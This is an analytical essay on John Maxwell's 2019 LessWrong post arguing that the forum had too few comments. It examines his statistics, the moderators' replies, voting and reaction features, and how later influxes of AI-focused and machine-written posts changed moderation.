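# John Maxwell's "The Case for a Bigger Audience": a 2019 argument about comments on LessWrong

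## Maxwell's argument that LessWrong had too few comments

"The Case for a Bigger Audience" is a post that John Maxwell (username John_Maxwell, not the author of leadership manuals) published on 9 February 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum for long essays about rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence. Maxwell thought the forum had plenty of good posts but too few people reading and answering them. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the forum, lists the post as a two-minute read with 68 points and 58 comments. The points are karma, a total of votes in which some members' votes count more than others'.

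LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson as its main writers. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the split to February 2009, when Yudkowsky's posts were used to seed a new community site and Hanson kept the old blog. The new site flourished for some years and then emptied. By November 2016, Anna Salamon (2016) was calling for its revival in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. She wanted a single conversation, a place where people reply to one another, share a vocabulary and build on earlier posts' arguments. She thought LessWrong used to be that place and that nothing had replaced it. Users who replied to her blamed unclear ownership, an unwieldy codebase and the loss of strong writers, above all Scott Alexander, whose own blog, Slate Star Codex, had by then far outgrown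 the forum.

The forum was revived in 2017. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, Oliver Habryka recounts deciding that year to rebuild its software from scratch and then recruiting a team. The new site was called LW 2.0, and the original became known as LW 1.0. Ruben Bloom (2019), in *Data Analysis of LW*, says the open beta began on 20 September 2017 and that the old site had nearly become a read-only archive. Bloom did the new team's analytics, and his numbers are important to the discussion below.

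Maxwell wrote not quite seventeen months after that opening. He began by praising the number and quality of posts, especially compared with the last days of LW 1.0, but he missed the discussion in the comments. Six posts he remembered well from "The Craft and the Community", a series Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 while moving over from Overcoming Bias, averaged 179 comments. The three curated posts (posts moderators choose to feature) on the homepage in February 2019 averaged 19, though all three had been up for at least two months. The older posts averaged about 9.4 times as many comments.

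Maxwell was concerned about the shortage of comments mostly for the sake of authors. A post with more readers has more effect, and some of those readers will think of things the author hadn't. His argument depends mainly on the claim that people write more comments when they have good reason to expect that others will read them and reply. A busy thread therefore encourages the next one, but nobody has a reason to comment first on a quiet site. Maxwell called this a virtuous cycle and thought the biggest risk to LW 2.0 was that it would fail to start. Authors would put work into posts, see little sign of readership, influence or useful feedback, and drift away. His remedy was to promote the site. The usual objection to promotion is that too many newcomers would overwhelm a community's norms, but he thought this objection had become somewhat weaker.

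### The six posts and the three

The comparison of 179 comments with 19 is a poor measurement. Maxwell chose the six old posts because they were memorable, and the posts people remember after ten years are likely to be the ones they argued about at the time, so he was partly selecting for comments. The moderators chose the three new posts on other grounds, and three posts with 57 comments in all is a tiny sample. If one of them had drawn as many comments as Maxwell's own post, the average would have been 32.

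Subject matter also skews the comparison. "The Craft and the Community" is about how a community of rationalists should organise itself, and every member of such a community has views on that. One user who replied to Maxwell looked at some old posts on meta-ethics, a more abstract subject, and counted only the comments made within a year, so that the posts gained no advantage from being a decade old. They found about 25 per post, close to Maxwell's 19. The same user thought that people in 2019 were writing about less accessible things, and did not want more comments if that meant dropping the difficult topics. Their count reduces the gap but does not eliminate it, because they also said that 25 was well below average for the time.

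Maxwell's post is also about the community, so its comment count offers a rough check. It drew 58 comments, and 179 is about three times as many. But this is only one post, and Maxwell more or less asked for comments in it.

GreaterWrong's archive page gives a fairer picture of the new site. It lists Maxwell's post among fifty from 6 to 12 February 2019, which have 498 comments in total, just under ten each, with a median of six. Ten have none. Maxwell's has the most, ahead of Wei Dai's "Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy" with 45, while the highest-scoring post of the week, "Probability space has 2 metrics", has 98 points and only 11 comments. These are present totals, so they include any later comments. Curated posts, at 19 comments, were getting about twice as many as the average post. The ordinary post of 2009 presumably also fell well short of the 179 comments Maxwell used for comparison.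 He overreached when he described a rise from 19 to 179, in the discussion, as a return to what used to be the status quo, because the higher figure was based on only six favourites.

### Did comments per post fall?

A yearly count of comments per post over the site's whole life would be useful here, but the longest record of LW 1.0's traffic, *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, measures pageviews and sessions instead. It uses Google Analytics figures that Vipul Naik obtained, and shows 52.2 million pageviews in 19.7 million sessions, with a general decline from early 2012 and a small upturn at the very end, after the revival effort began. One reader concluded from the charts that pageviews had not yet dropped below their 2010 level, even if commenting had. That is a problem for Maxwell's argument, which treats audience size and the number of comments as interchangeable.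 In his own thread, Maxwell acknowledged that he had assumed readership and comment numbers track each other closely, and that this might be untrue.

*History of LessWrong: Some Data Graphics* (Said, 2018) plots the right quantity, comments per post, from the site's early days until three months before Maxwell wrote. Readers interpreted the plots differently, so they settled little. One saw a slow decline, and thought comments per post a more reliable sign of the site's health than the number of posts, which attention-seeking could keep high. A member of the site's team replied that the median had risen a bit since the relaunch and that the average had probably stayed about the same. He attributed the flat average to Scott Alexander, whose posts still attracted very long comment threads, but now on his own blog. A third reader missed the days when the site got hundreds of comments a day and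 keeping up meant writing your own code to collect them. The fifty posts of February 2019 averaged about 71 comments for each day of posting.

Bloom's May 2019 analysis comes closest to showing whether posts were getting fewer comments than before. He found that posts, votes and views had picked up after what he calls the Great Decline of 2015 to 2017, but commenting had not and remained far below its historical levels. The number of people posting each month was about 75 per cent of the old figure. Comments per post must therefore have been lower than in LW 1.0's good years, unless the people posting were each writing far fewer posts. This is an inference from his charts, which count people rather than posts or comments, include only those who had logged in, and leave out posts with two upvotes or fewer. Bloom vouches only for the general trends. Consistent with this inference, one user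 in Maxwell's thread compared their own posts over four years and found that the average number of comments had dropped noticeably.

The team member's rising median is consistent with Bloom's comparison because he was comparing LW 2.0 with the nearly deserted site it replaced, while Bloom was comparing it with the site in its prime. Together, these comparisons suggest that the shortage of comments began before the relaunch and continued after it.

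A fall in comments per post need not be bad news. One user remarked to Maxwell, "More articles, fewer comments per article", and suggested that the two were connected, because clever people with time to comment are in limited supply and more posts leave fewer of them for each. Another recalled that before the relaunch people had complained of too few posts but never of too few comments. They guessed that this was because LW 1.0 multiplied the karma on posts by ten, which raised the stakes of posting so much that people put their energy into comments instead. On either account, the ratio fell because posting got healthier. Some of that may be right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the decline Bloom reported was in total comments, and spreading the same comments over more posts would not have reduced the total.

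Some of the missing comments may also have been small talk. The median post on LW 2.0 was about 1,000 words long, twice the median for the old site, where the median in the Discussion section was around 300. Bloom guesses that people once used LessWrong for some of what they later did on Facebook, and that the new site served a different need. Weekly counts are roughly consistent with this, since the average active commenter left fewer comments than before, and the group who left four or more a week had shrunk both in number and as a share of all commenters.

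So Maxwell was right about the direction. For the size of the fall, nothing in the site's data supports a factor of nine.

### The cycle

There is less evidence that comments lead to more comments than that commenting had declined, though some such effect is hard to doubt. A newcomer told Maxwell that they would probably have written more if there had been more comments and discussion, particularly since what they had to offer was unpolished and they wanted input on it. There is also a hint of this in Bloom's figures, which show that the median user visited on four or five days a month up to 2014 and on two or three by 2019. Bloom suggested that the fall in visits might be related to the drop in commenting, because being in the middle of an exchange is a reason to come back.

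A commenter on Bloom's analysis argued that because LW 2.0 had a high turnover of users but a stable total, newcomers and leavers were almost exactly cancelling out, so a tiny improvement in retention would produce exponential growth and a drop would produce exponential decline. This is too strong as stated. If 100 people join every month and 80 per cent of those present stay on to the next, the site settles at 500 people. If 85 per cent stay, it settles at about 667. Growth compounds only if the number of newcomers, or the share who stay, rises with the number already there, which Maxwell's cycle in effect assumes. Bloom took a first look at retention and found that the share of new users still returning after three months had dropped from about 20 per cent historically to 5 per cent. He marked the figure as low confidence, and it doesn't show whether a livelier comment section would have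 kept the users who left.

Authors did not leave LessWrong. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a 2024 fundraising appeal from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Habryka runs, reports that activity on almost every measure had grown four- or fivefold since 2017, to about twice the peak of LW 1.0. Maxwell could argue that the cycle had finally started. But the appeal attributes the 2023 peak to the launch of ChatGPT and two widely read pieces by Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, which brought in people whom a better comment section could not have attracted.

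The growth also did not restore the old ratio of comments to posts. Lightcone counts about 30,000 additional posts and 100,000 additional comments over the period, or a little over three comments per post. It puts the additional posts and comments at about 50 million words each, so the comments were long, averaging roughly 500 words.

### Had the new site produced any ideas that stuck?

As further evidence that posts were going unread, Maxwell asked whether anything on LW 2.0 had given the community a new name for a concept, as "the sanity waterline" once had. That phrase comes from the 2009 series and refers to the general level of reasoning in a population, which one might hope to raise until the cruder errors disappear. If there was nothing comparable, Maxwell suggested, the posts might not be reaching a big enough audience.

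One reply listed fourteen concepts, including "Embedded Agency" (the problem of a reasoner who is part of the world it reasons about), "Slack" (spare capacity), "Demon Threads", "Out to Get You", "Common Knowledge" and "Goodhart's Law". The writer said they had used most of these more than 20 times in real life because of discussions on LW 2.0, and a few closer to 2,000 times. Someone who knew the writer thought 2,000 sounded far too high, but after some rough arithmetic decided that it matched their experience of spending time with the writer.

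A third user was less impressed. Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it, is much older than LW 2.0, and this user had never seen anyone use the four new terms the post introduced for regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial versions of the law. The writer of the list conceded that the posts hadn't invented all these terms, but said they were the reason for using them so often. This concession weakens the list as an answer to the literal question, which asked for new handles. The reply is a better answer to the worry behind the question, because a post that gets people to use an old idea every week has clearly had an effect. But the list can't show how far the habit extended beyond one enthusiastic member and their friends.

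Lightcone's later appeal includes testimony about "Embedded Agency", at least, from the researcher David Manheim, who says the terms and concepts in that 2018 series became a key part of his intellectual toolkit. The series came out before Maxwell wrote, when LessWrong had the audience he thought too small. Lightcone also traces "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, to LessWrong comments, and notes that the head of the US Federal Trade Commission has since answered a question about hers. The phrase's spread suggests that comments can be valuable, though Lightcone doesn't say when it was coined, and it may come from the old site.

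The sharpest objection was to Maxwell's inference rather than his list. Another user thought he had cause and effect the wrong way round, and could imagine only one way in which a small audience would stop good concepts from taking root, which was that too few people already in the community were reading the posts. A handle is useful among people who have read the same thing. The user asked why, in that case, most of Maxwell's remedies were about advertising to the outside world. This is a good objection, but it weakens the remedies more than the diagnosis. Another commenter offered a version of the diagnosis that survives it. They seldom saw LessWrong posts linked on social media, which gave them a vague feeling that the site was retaining less of its own core than it should.

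## The proposals for promoting the site and the moderators' reply

Maxwell ended his post with four ideas for promoting the site and offered to think of more if the moderators wanted them. One was to have Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist with a popular blog, mention LessWrong there, because the site's new voting system resembled a scheme of his. Another was to buy advertisements on Google, as a member had done in 2010. Maxwell later said that the ads were the only one of his ideas that didn't select heavily for suitable readers. He had brought them up mostly to show how far the site could safely go.

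### Eigendemocracy

Aaronson calls the scheme eigendemocracy. A vote counts for more when it comes from someone whom other trusted people trust. The definition is circular, but it has a solution. Suppose Ada divides her approval equally between Bo and Cy, Bo gives all of his to Ada, Cy divides his equally between Ada and Di, and Di gives all of hers to Ada. Each person's trust is the approval they receive, weighted by the trust of whoever gives it. If the shares add up to one, Ada gets 4/9, Bo and Cy get 2/9 each, and Di gets 1/9. Bo and Di each receive half of one person's approval, but Bo ends up with twice as much trust because his comes from Ada, who has twice as much trust as Cy. For thousands of users, the same calculation means finding the eigenvector of a large matrix, which explains the name. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by their links in much the same way.

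Habryka said in 2017 that he was experimenting with eigendemocracy, but the system he had built for LW 2.0 was simpler. It set the weight of a vote at the logarithm, to base 5, of the voter's karma, so a member with 25 karma had a vote worth 2 and a member with 15,625 had one worth 6. This is slightly circular, as eigendemocracy is, because members with heavier votes also hand out more karma, but it doesn't solve for everyone's trust at once. Maxwell was therefore generous in calling the site "a real-life instance of eigendemocracy". One user also doubted that Aaronson deserved the credit, since they remembered discussing a similar change on the old site. None of this would have mattered much for a mention on a blog. People who enjoy reading about linear algebra and voting are probably close to the audience LessWrong wanted.

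### The ads of 2010

Louie (2010), in *Currently Buying AdWords for LessWrong*, reported spending a few hundred dollars of his own money on Google ads for individual posts. Clicks cost about 4 cents each, and he guessed that 0.5 to 1 per cent of the people who clicked would get involved. That works out at $4 to $8 per person, and he settled on about $6 as the price of one new rationalist. Many of his ads targeted searches about quantum mechanics and led to a post on the many-worlds interpretation. He wanted suggestions for other posts that a stranger could read without preparation.

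Good search terms were harder to find than good posts. One member proposed targeting people who searched for "philosophy", but had been surprised to see many results about cosmetics. Louie explained that Philosophy was a cosmetics brand. He said that people don't search for "rationality" either, but for answers to specific questions, and that LessWrong rarely appeared in those results.

The campaign had brought in two or three participants when Louie reported on it, and by "participants" he mostly meant readers. He counted about 5,000 regular daily readers and 200 people who commented in a given month, so 96 per cent of readers did not comment. He expected the ads to attract no more than about five new commenters a year, which is the figure relevant to Maxwell's problem. If a reader costs $6, which was Louie's optimistic estimate, and one reader in 25 comments, a commenter costs $150.

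A user called RHollerith objected only to the speed of growth. LessWrong was still absorbing the readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction, and RHollerith feared that a further influx would make it a worse place to learn, and that this decline would be much harder to reverse than to prevent. Members already found voting on comments tiring, and anyone who registered could start voting at once. RHollerith suggested that newcomers should need 20 karma before they could vote, and that someone should track the share of votes and comments coming from accounts more than two years old. If that share fell steeply, promotion should stop for a while. This was a sensible thing to measure, although no account would have qualified yet because LessWrong was only twenty months old.

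Louie liked the karma requirement. On capacity, he estimated that the world had about 500,000 English speakers with an IQ of 145 or more, a hundred times the site's daily readership. He added that LessWrong had less than 15 per cent as much content as a forum about the arcade game Dance Dance Revolution, which ranked last on a list of 2,246 large message boards. But RHollerith had asked how quickly the site could teach newcomers its habits, and the number of clever people in the world has little to do with that. Louie conceded that growing a hundredfold too quickly might fail.

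Maxwell cited the ads in 2019 and said they hadn't been terrible. This is true, but two or three new readers could hardly have done any harm. The campaign shows only that a few hundred dollars of advertising is safe, and it gives some reason to think advertising is a poor way to get comments.

### Scaling too early

The first moderator to reply was presumably Ben Pace, who ran the new site with Habryka, since a colleague in the thread calls him Ben. Pace took Maxwell to be asking whether LessWrong should grow tenfold, and thought this a fair question for anything like a start-up. But he said that many start-ups raise a lot of money and grow before their product is ready, and then crash. He gave the example of the blogging platform Medium, which had laid off a third of its staff. He thought LessWrong's product was still being worked out. He would rather write introductory texts on AI alignment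 (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) and find ways to show which ideas the site needed. He said he would quickly change his mind if engagement were falling, but his impression was that it was slowly rising.

Pace also questioned whether the number of comments was the right target. He thought it possible, but not obvious, that ten times as many comments in a quarter would mean ten times, or even three times, as much progress on rationality or alignment. He would have been slightly more impressed by a tenfold rise in answers scoring above 50 karma on the site's new question-and-answer feature, though he admitted that people could easily game that number too, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

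Maxwell replied that anyone could inflate the count with useless one-line comments, but that the relevant question was whether more readers would be useful. He thought they would be if they were good readers, and that most of his methods would ensure this. His reply answers the objection about spam but doesn't address sincere comments that add up to very little, which LessWrong has since had plenty of. LessWrong's *LW moderation*, an index of posts on the subject, includes a 2023 post of moderators' notes on threads involving two users. It has 560 comments, about three times Maxwell's old average of 179, but a score of only 51, and few members would count the thread among the site's major intellectual successes.

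Maxwell also argued that a return to 179 comments would not be extraordinary growth. He cited the investor Paul Graham, who considers 5 to 7 per cent a week a good growth rate for a start-up in his programme, Y Combinator. A site growing at 5 per cent a week becomes about 12.6 times as large in a year (Maxwell said 12), and one growing at 7 per cent becomes almost 34 times as large. At 5 per cent, the average curated post would go from 19 comments to 179 in about 46 weeks. Maxwell doubted that LessWrong had grown twelvefold in the past year and didn't insist that it should, but he thought it could grow faster than it was growing.

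The site never came close to that rate. The growth Lightcone reported for 2017 to 2024 works out at 22 to 26 per cent a year, or about 0.4 per cent a week, which would be a failure for a start-up by Graham's standard. It still took LessWrong well past its old peak, so the start-up comparison, which both men accepted, probably led them to overestimate how fast a forum needs to grow or is likely to grow.

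Maxwell's better argument for growth was that it reveals what users need. A forum shaped only by feedback from a small group of early members will fit them too closely, just as a start-up can build a product that suits only its first customers. He also cited the entrepreneurs' saying that if your first launch doesn't embarrass you, you launched too late. But growth reveals what the new users want, and the people running a forum with a purpose may not want to provide it. LessWrong's moderators had to choose whether to provide it four years later.

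### Addictive research

Pace also didn't want many of the community's core members spending ten hours a day on LessWrong, and thought that a site that kept alignment researchers hooked could easily do net harm. He acknowledged that Maxwell had proposed nothing addictive, but other ways of raising the number of comments were addictive, such as showing users their karma score on every page, as LW 1.0 had done.

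Maxwell replied, "What if we could make AI alignment research addictive?" He wanted LessWrong to be more addictive. He would have liked to feel an urge to read someone's alignment post and win karma with a clever comment, but he didn't expect enough votes and replies to feel it. He thought the real danger was lost focus, as when a researcher working on equations wonders whether someone has attacked the comment they posted that morning. He thought slower discussions would prevent this better than a smaller audience would.

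The distinction is useful, because spending an hour criticising someone's proof is different from spending it refreshing a page. But the two are hard to separate when the same reward drives both. Maxwell said it didn't seem totally unreasonable to treat his upvotes as a proxy for his progress. Pace had just warned against trusting this kind of proxy. A researcher who works for karma has a reason to choose topics that many voters can follow.

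### The second moderator

Another moderator agreed with much of what Pace had said but was more encouraging, and thought all four of Maxwell's ideas were worth trying. They expected to be ready to experiment with a broader audience within two or three months, but wanted to wait until they trusted the site to turn more contributions into real intellectual progress. They thought the question-and-answer part of the site was most likely to scale first, because a large audience can do useful work on a well-posed question.

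They had in mind a future version of the feature that would link related questions, keep questions visible after they left the front page, and let readers track the major open ones. One user wanted these improvements made before any attempt to grow. Another replied that a system for relating questions should wait until the site had many questions to tune it with. This reply supports Maxwell's case more than anyone in the thread remarked, because if the feature needs a bigger audience's questions to become ready, it can't be ready before that audience arrives, and the site has to start with an imperfect version.

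A visitor who ran growth at a start-up thought the whole site looked designed not to attract a large audience, and advised its owners to be explicit about their goals. The reply was that the goal was to attract a larger share of the few people who cared about LessWrong's subjects, rather than a large audience in absolute terms.

### Eternal September

The usual fear about promoting a forum is called Eternal September. Every September, a wave of new students joined Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and took some weeks to learn its manners. From 1993, commercial providers began letting in the general public, and newcomers kept arriving all year round.

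A commenter on *LessWrong could grow a lot, but we're doing it wrong*, a post from earlier in the same debate, explained how the damage happens. A culture survives while most exchanges include at least one person who knows it, and fails once newcomers are mainly talking to other newcomers. If people reply to each other at random and newcomers write 10 per cent of the comments, only 1 per cent of exchanges are between two newcomers, so the early stages of an influx look harmless. That share rises to 9 per cent when newcomers write 30 per cent of the comments, and to 49 per cent when they write 70 per cent. The commenter added that newcomers may copy the culture's form but miss its spirit, which is harder for a moderator to catch than rudeness.

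Maxwell gave two reasons for worrying less than people used to about Eternal September, the decline in discussion quality when many new users join a site. First, the rest of the internet had become more addictive since LW 1.0, so anyone willing to read long essays already had an unusual attention span. Second, the designers of the new voting system had intended it largely to prevent such a decline.

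The voting system is a weaker defence than it sounds, because it can preserve a forum's standards only while people who hold those standards have most of the voting power. Under the 2017 weights, a vote's value grew only with the logarithm of the voter's karma, so seven newcomers with a vote worth 1 each could overrule a veteran with 15,625 karma. Heavier weights would create a different problem. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, which attacks the system, argues that weighted votes teach everyone to assume that the big names are right, even though most members know that this isn't always so. Its remedies include sorting comments by unweighted votes. Aaronson conceded that no method of adding up preferences can help once a whole society's values have turned upside down.

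### What the newcomers were like

In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, posted in April 2023 after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the moderator Raemon wrote that many new users seemed to have come to discuss AI rather than out of any commitment to the site's standards of argument. This shift had been under way for a few years but had become much more extreme within a few months. In *LW moderation*, posted the same month, Bloom wrote that the standard the moderators enforce depends on how many new people are arriving. RHollerith had wanted to slow the arrivals when the site couldn't absorb them, but by 2023 the moderators couldn't do that, so they raised the standard for admitting new users.

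The moderators advised newcomers to treat a first post like a university application and to make its main point within about three sentences. They would scrutinize posts about AI more closely because there were so many. They advised anyone whose AI post did not meet their standard to read for about 16 hours, think for about four and then try again. They also began putting rejected posts on a public page so that anyone could check their decisions.

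One newcomer objected to hearing this from a community that, in their view, resented academia for ignoring people without credentials. Another user denied caring what academics thought. But the complaint had some basis, because when Habryka planned the new site, he listed first among the old site's virtues that people could contribute without formal credentials. A moderator replied that explaining the basics isn't much of a burden when there are few newcomers, but becomes impossible when they threaten to outnumber everyone else.

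Maxwell's filter had worked, in a way. The newcomers had patience for long essays, and many brought their own. But the moderators said they were likely to reject some kinds of newcomers' first posts, including "long manifestos". Patience for long essays turned out to be a poor guide to whether someone would argue carefully, and the moderators still had to read what came in despite the voting system.

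The influx shows that a site can't rely on its format to choose its audience, and that Pace was right to want better systems in place before a crowd arrived. It doesn't show that Maxwell's promotion would have done harm, because his proposals didn't cause it, and Aaronson's readers would probably have been easier to absorb than people who had just discovered chatbots. Smaller experiments in 2019 might have taught the moderators something about handling the crowd that came anyway.

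Language models then removed what was left of the filter, since writing a long essay no longer required patience. The moderators wrote their first rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, in response to a growing number of submissions that looked wholly or partly machine-written. They allowed AI as an assistant but told authors to add significant value, vouch for everything in the result and spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 20 minutes for a 1,000-word post.

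According to Raemon, in *Raemon's Shortform*, between 10 and 20 new users a day were submitting posts framed as case studies of discovering an emergent, recursive process while talking to a language model. Most of the writing looked machine-generated. In the week Maxwell published his argument for a bigger audience, LessWrong received about seven posts a day on all subjects, fewer than the daily submissions in this one, mostly unwanted genre. Raemon suspected that the models themselves were recommending LessWrong as the place to publish.

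In 2026 the moderators tightened the rules again, in *New LessWrong editor, also an update to our LLM policy*. First-time users may include almost no machine-written text. Established users may include it in marked blocks, but software now rejects their posts too if the unmarked text looks too much like a model's, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold for rejection. They admitted that they had enforced the old rule fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones. They made the change because readers use a post to learn what its author believes, and a sentence the author didn't write may not express those beliefs.

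Some established members objected. One was two-thirds of the way through a long series, dictating each post and having Claude, Anthropic's model, tidy the transcript, and saw nothing wrong with the results. The member later called the tidied transcripts basically useless and reported rewriting everything by hand. Another critic thought the rules would drive experiments in automated alignment research to other sites, because good work would also have to overcome a stigma. A moderator replied by asking the critic to look through the list of rejected posts.

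## Why readers stayed silent and what users proposed

Many of the people who answered Maxwell thought LessWrong had enough readers but gave them too little reason to write. One had read nearly every post for several months but rarely commented except to thank an author, because they felt they had little to add. Advertising might have brought in more readers like this one.

Another user thought readers respond to style more than subject. Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander both write fiction and posts on random topics, and they get plenty of comments whatever the subject, so perhaps people enjoy the prose and then decide that the topic must interest them. This user advised Maxwell to keep writing well and let popularity follow. But Yudkowsky and Alexander also had large followings by 2019, so their example fits Maxwell's theory about audience size roughly as well.

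The user who blamed the tenfold karma that posts earned on LW 1.0 suggested trying a smaller multiplier. If the old multiplier also applied to downvotes, an author lost 50 karma for a post that ended at minus 5, but only 5 for a comment with the same score. Restoring some of that risk might produce more comments, but it could also scare off the authors Maxwell wanted to keep.

One user gave an explanation closer to Maxwell's own. They still felt that more people would see a discussion on Facebook, either because not everyone was on LessWrong or because there was no evidence that they were. If the problem was a lack of evidence, the site could get more comments from its existing readers by making them more visible to one another.

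### What draws comments

*Writing That Provokes Comments* discussed the lack of comments in 2017, within about two weeks of LW 2.0's opening. Its author admired the new site's posts but wanted more discussion of them, and realized they were contributing to the shortage themselves. They would read a beautiful essay, agree with it, have nothing to say, upvote it and move on.

The author listed six ways to get comments. A writer can be wrong, since people enjoy correcting mistakes, or controversial, so that the people correcting them also argue with each other. They can choose a subject that readers feel qualified to discuss, whether or not those readers are. They can write about social norms, which people watch closely because they fear ending up on the wrong side of them. They can inspire a fandom, as Yudkowsky did, or leave readers with an unsolved problem they care about.

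The author was describing these methods, not recommending them, and singled out only the unsolved problem as fine. They had caught themselves writing about norms and personal habits to get comments, which are socially validating. They had also watched people fail to interest anyone in something important and gradually turn to provocation, which worked. The author feared an arms race for attention that would end in something like BuzzFeed.

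Maxwell based the list on a year's thought and a look at the comment counts on his own recent posts. Commenters mostly agreed with it. One blogger used to get the most comments on what they considered their worst posts, and found that half-formed ideas with some facts and references did better than finished theories. Maxwell thought this was partly because a theory takes longer to check, and partly because it feels worse to criticise a theory someone is attached to than a rough idea. After another week's thought, his advice was to "be slightly wrong, and leave people with unsolved problems".

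Someone who had written about the card game Magic expected one comment per thousand page views, and thought LessWrong was doing astoundingly well by comparison. At that rate, the 19 comments that disappointed Maxwell would have required 19,000 views.

Another reply mentioned Warnock's dilemma, named after Bryan Warnock, which is the difficulty of telling why a post got no replies. The post may be so thorough that nobody has anything to add, or it may be nonsense that nobody can be bothered to correct. Perhaps nobody read it, or readers didn't understand it and didn't think it worth asking, or they didn't care.

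Promotion is the obvious remedy if nobody read a post, but votes can often show that people did. The highest-scoring post of Maxwell's week drew only 11 comments. People evidently read and liked it, but many of them had nothing to say.

Maxwell's own post shows how much a post's subject affects the number of comments it gets. It drew 58 comments, while the median post that week drew six from the same audience. Maxwell called this a healthy number and wondered whether saying he wanted comments had prompted them. He now doubted that readership and comments were correlated, so he suggested comparing views, comments and votes across the site's database. A reply on 20 February 2019 referred him to the 2017 list. His post was on something many people felt qualified to discuss, it concerned the community's social life, and it left room for readers to disagree or propose solutions.

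A change of subject can raise the number of comments nearly tenfold with no change in readership. Readership may still affect comments, because a bigger audience might have raised the counts on all fifty of that week's posts.

### Signed votes and reactions

One user suggested letting people sign their upvotes. They argued that learning Wei Dai liked your post means far more than learning it gained 4 karma, and that signing an upvote takes Wei Dai much less effort than writing a comment. Others liked the idea but worried about cluttering the interface. One expected this kind of social proof to matter a great deal, but was wary of a design that encouraged readers to think an idea was better because someone important had endorsed it.

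The best objection to signed votes came from a user who preferred LessWrong to Facebook because signed votes made them nervous. They worried that something they had endorsed might turn out to be wrong, and that if they signed votes regularly, people would start to wonder why they hadn't signed a particular one. They expected to sign only when it seemed really important, "but at that point I might as well just write a comment".

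Another idea was to ask anyone who downvoted a post to explain why, or to require a comment with each strong downvote. In *FB/Discord Style Reacts*, a proposal that other posts were citing by June 2019, a moderator predicted that people who have to justify their votes will mostly stop giving feedback, but acknowledged that this was a guess an experiment could test. They preferred to add reactions, ready-made labels such as "this comment changed my mind", which would show who had left them while votes stayed anonymous. The moderator had wanted something like this for a year, since before Maxwell's thread.

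One reader predicted that reactions would make LessWrong more toxic, and that named reactions would be worse. This reader tried never to react to anything on social media, so that nobody could read meaning into a missing reaction. Someone used to the chat programs Slack and Discord replied that they hadn't seen people do that.

LessWrong introduced named reactions in 2023. On 28 May, Ruby (2023) (Bloom's username) announced in *You now can enable reacts on your own posts!* that authors could switch them on. The team then made them the default on half of new posts and soon on all, and retitled the announcement *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts*. Readers could also attach a reaction to a phrase in a comment. The current list of reactions includes "Agreed", for people who want the writer to know they agreed. This is close to the signed upvote of 2019, except that it supplements the anonymous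 vote.

One user called reactions the coolest feature they had seen in discussion software for years. Another thought the "I already addressed this" reaction was a rude answer to a long paragraph. Another worry was that icons would replace some of the comments on a site whose users wrote in full sentences. One user proposed enabling reactions on a random half of new posts and comparing how much people wrote. The team enabled them on all posts, partly because it doubted the sample would be big enough for interesting comparisons. The best clue to how reactions affected commenting is anecdotal. A moderator who later revised the list of reactions removed "Elaborate" because, as far as they could remember, it had never caused anyone to elaborate.

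### Agreement and quality

The user who proposed signed upvotes also wanted to separate "I agree with this" from "I want to see more stuff like this". LessWrong tested several new voting systems, including one in January 2022 in jimrandomh's *Open Thread* (2022), where Maxwell commented. On 24 June that year, it added an agreement vote to all new comment threads. Unlike the older vote, the agreement vote doesn't affect a comment's visibility or its author's karma. A comment might have plus 20 karma and minus 10 agreement, for example, if readers valued it but thought it was wrong.

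The team wanted to let readers show appreciation for good comments that many of them disagreed with. It had tried the system on more than 15 threads and thought people communicated better about what was true. The 2019 proposal would have displayed agreement only when voters signed it, but the team kept agreement votes anonymous.

In the complaint most relevant to Maxwell, a user feared that the new button would satisfy their urge to disagree. Without it, they had to write a comment, which made them work out exactly what they disagreed with. A user called Duncan was upset to see one of their comments at +8 karma and −9 agreement, and felt like never commenting on LessWrong again. Ordinary downvotes didn't affect them this way. The feature could plausibly reduce commenting in both ways, but many users were pleased with it, and one said that in retrospect it was "a really great addition to the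 website".

The EA Forum, a sister site for effective altruists, adopted the two-vote system about two months later, and a discussion there, *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, reports a strong correlation between the two scores. Voters may still reward opinions they share, or good comments may persuade people. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The agreement vote is most useful in the minority of cases where the scores differ.

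In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, the user TurnTrout argues that the author's name, karma and agreement score above a comment, and the reactions beside it, bias the reader. TurnTrout cites a 2013 experiment on a social news site, in which a random initial upvote made positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. A small test on LessWrong the same year, using posts by eight authors, found no statistically significant effect. TurnTrout would hide the scores for the first hour and move them below the text.

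Habryka replied that he reads perhaps 10 per cent of what he scrolls past and needs the scores to choose what to read. He thought that moving both votes below the text was often right, though tricky with long comments. But he didn't want to move the agreement vote alone, because separating agreement from approval had become "a really important cultural touchstone" and putting the two votes apart would blur the distinction. If scores were hidden for an hour, he could still use them to choose among older comments. But a user who had once hidden such signals lost much of their motivation to read anything, which suggests that the user who proposed signed upvotes was right about the pull of social information.

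### Share buttons

One of Maxwell's respondents wanted buttons for sharing posts on social media, with a count of the readers each sharer brought in. For example, an author might learn that 25 people had come because Wei Dai shared the post on Facebook, and could follow a link to read the discussion there. The respondent also wanted the site to post newly curated articles to Twitter and Facebook automatically.

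A critic wanted to keep Facebook and Twitter as far from LessWrong as possible, and thought the buttons would move discussion off the site when the aim was to have more of it there. The proposer replied that authors want as many readers as possible. The critic answered that what is best for one author may not be best for the forum, and asked where the proposer would rather discuss a post. The proposer also preferred LessWrong, but argued that many people on Facebook would never otherwise see the post, and that those who clicked could comment in both places. The proposer added that incoming links would raise LessWrong in Google's results.

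Neither had figures, but the critic had the better case on comments. Someone who sees a post on Facebook can comment right there, where friends are likely to answer. The buttons would probably have brought authors more readers without changing the comment section much.

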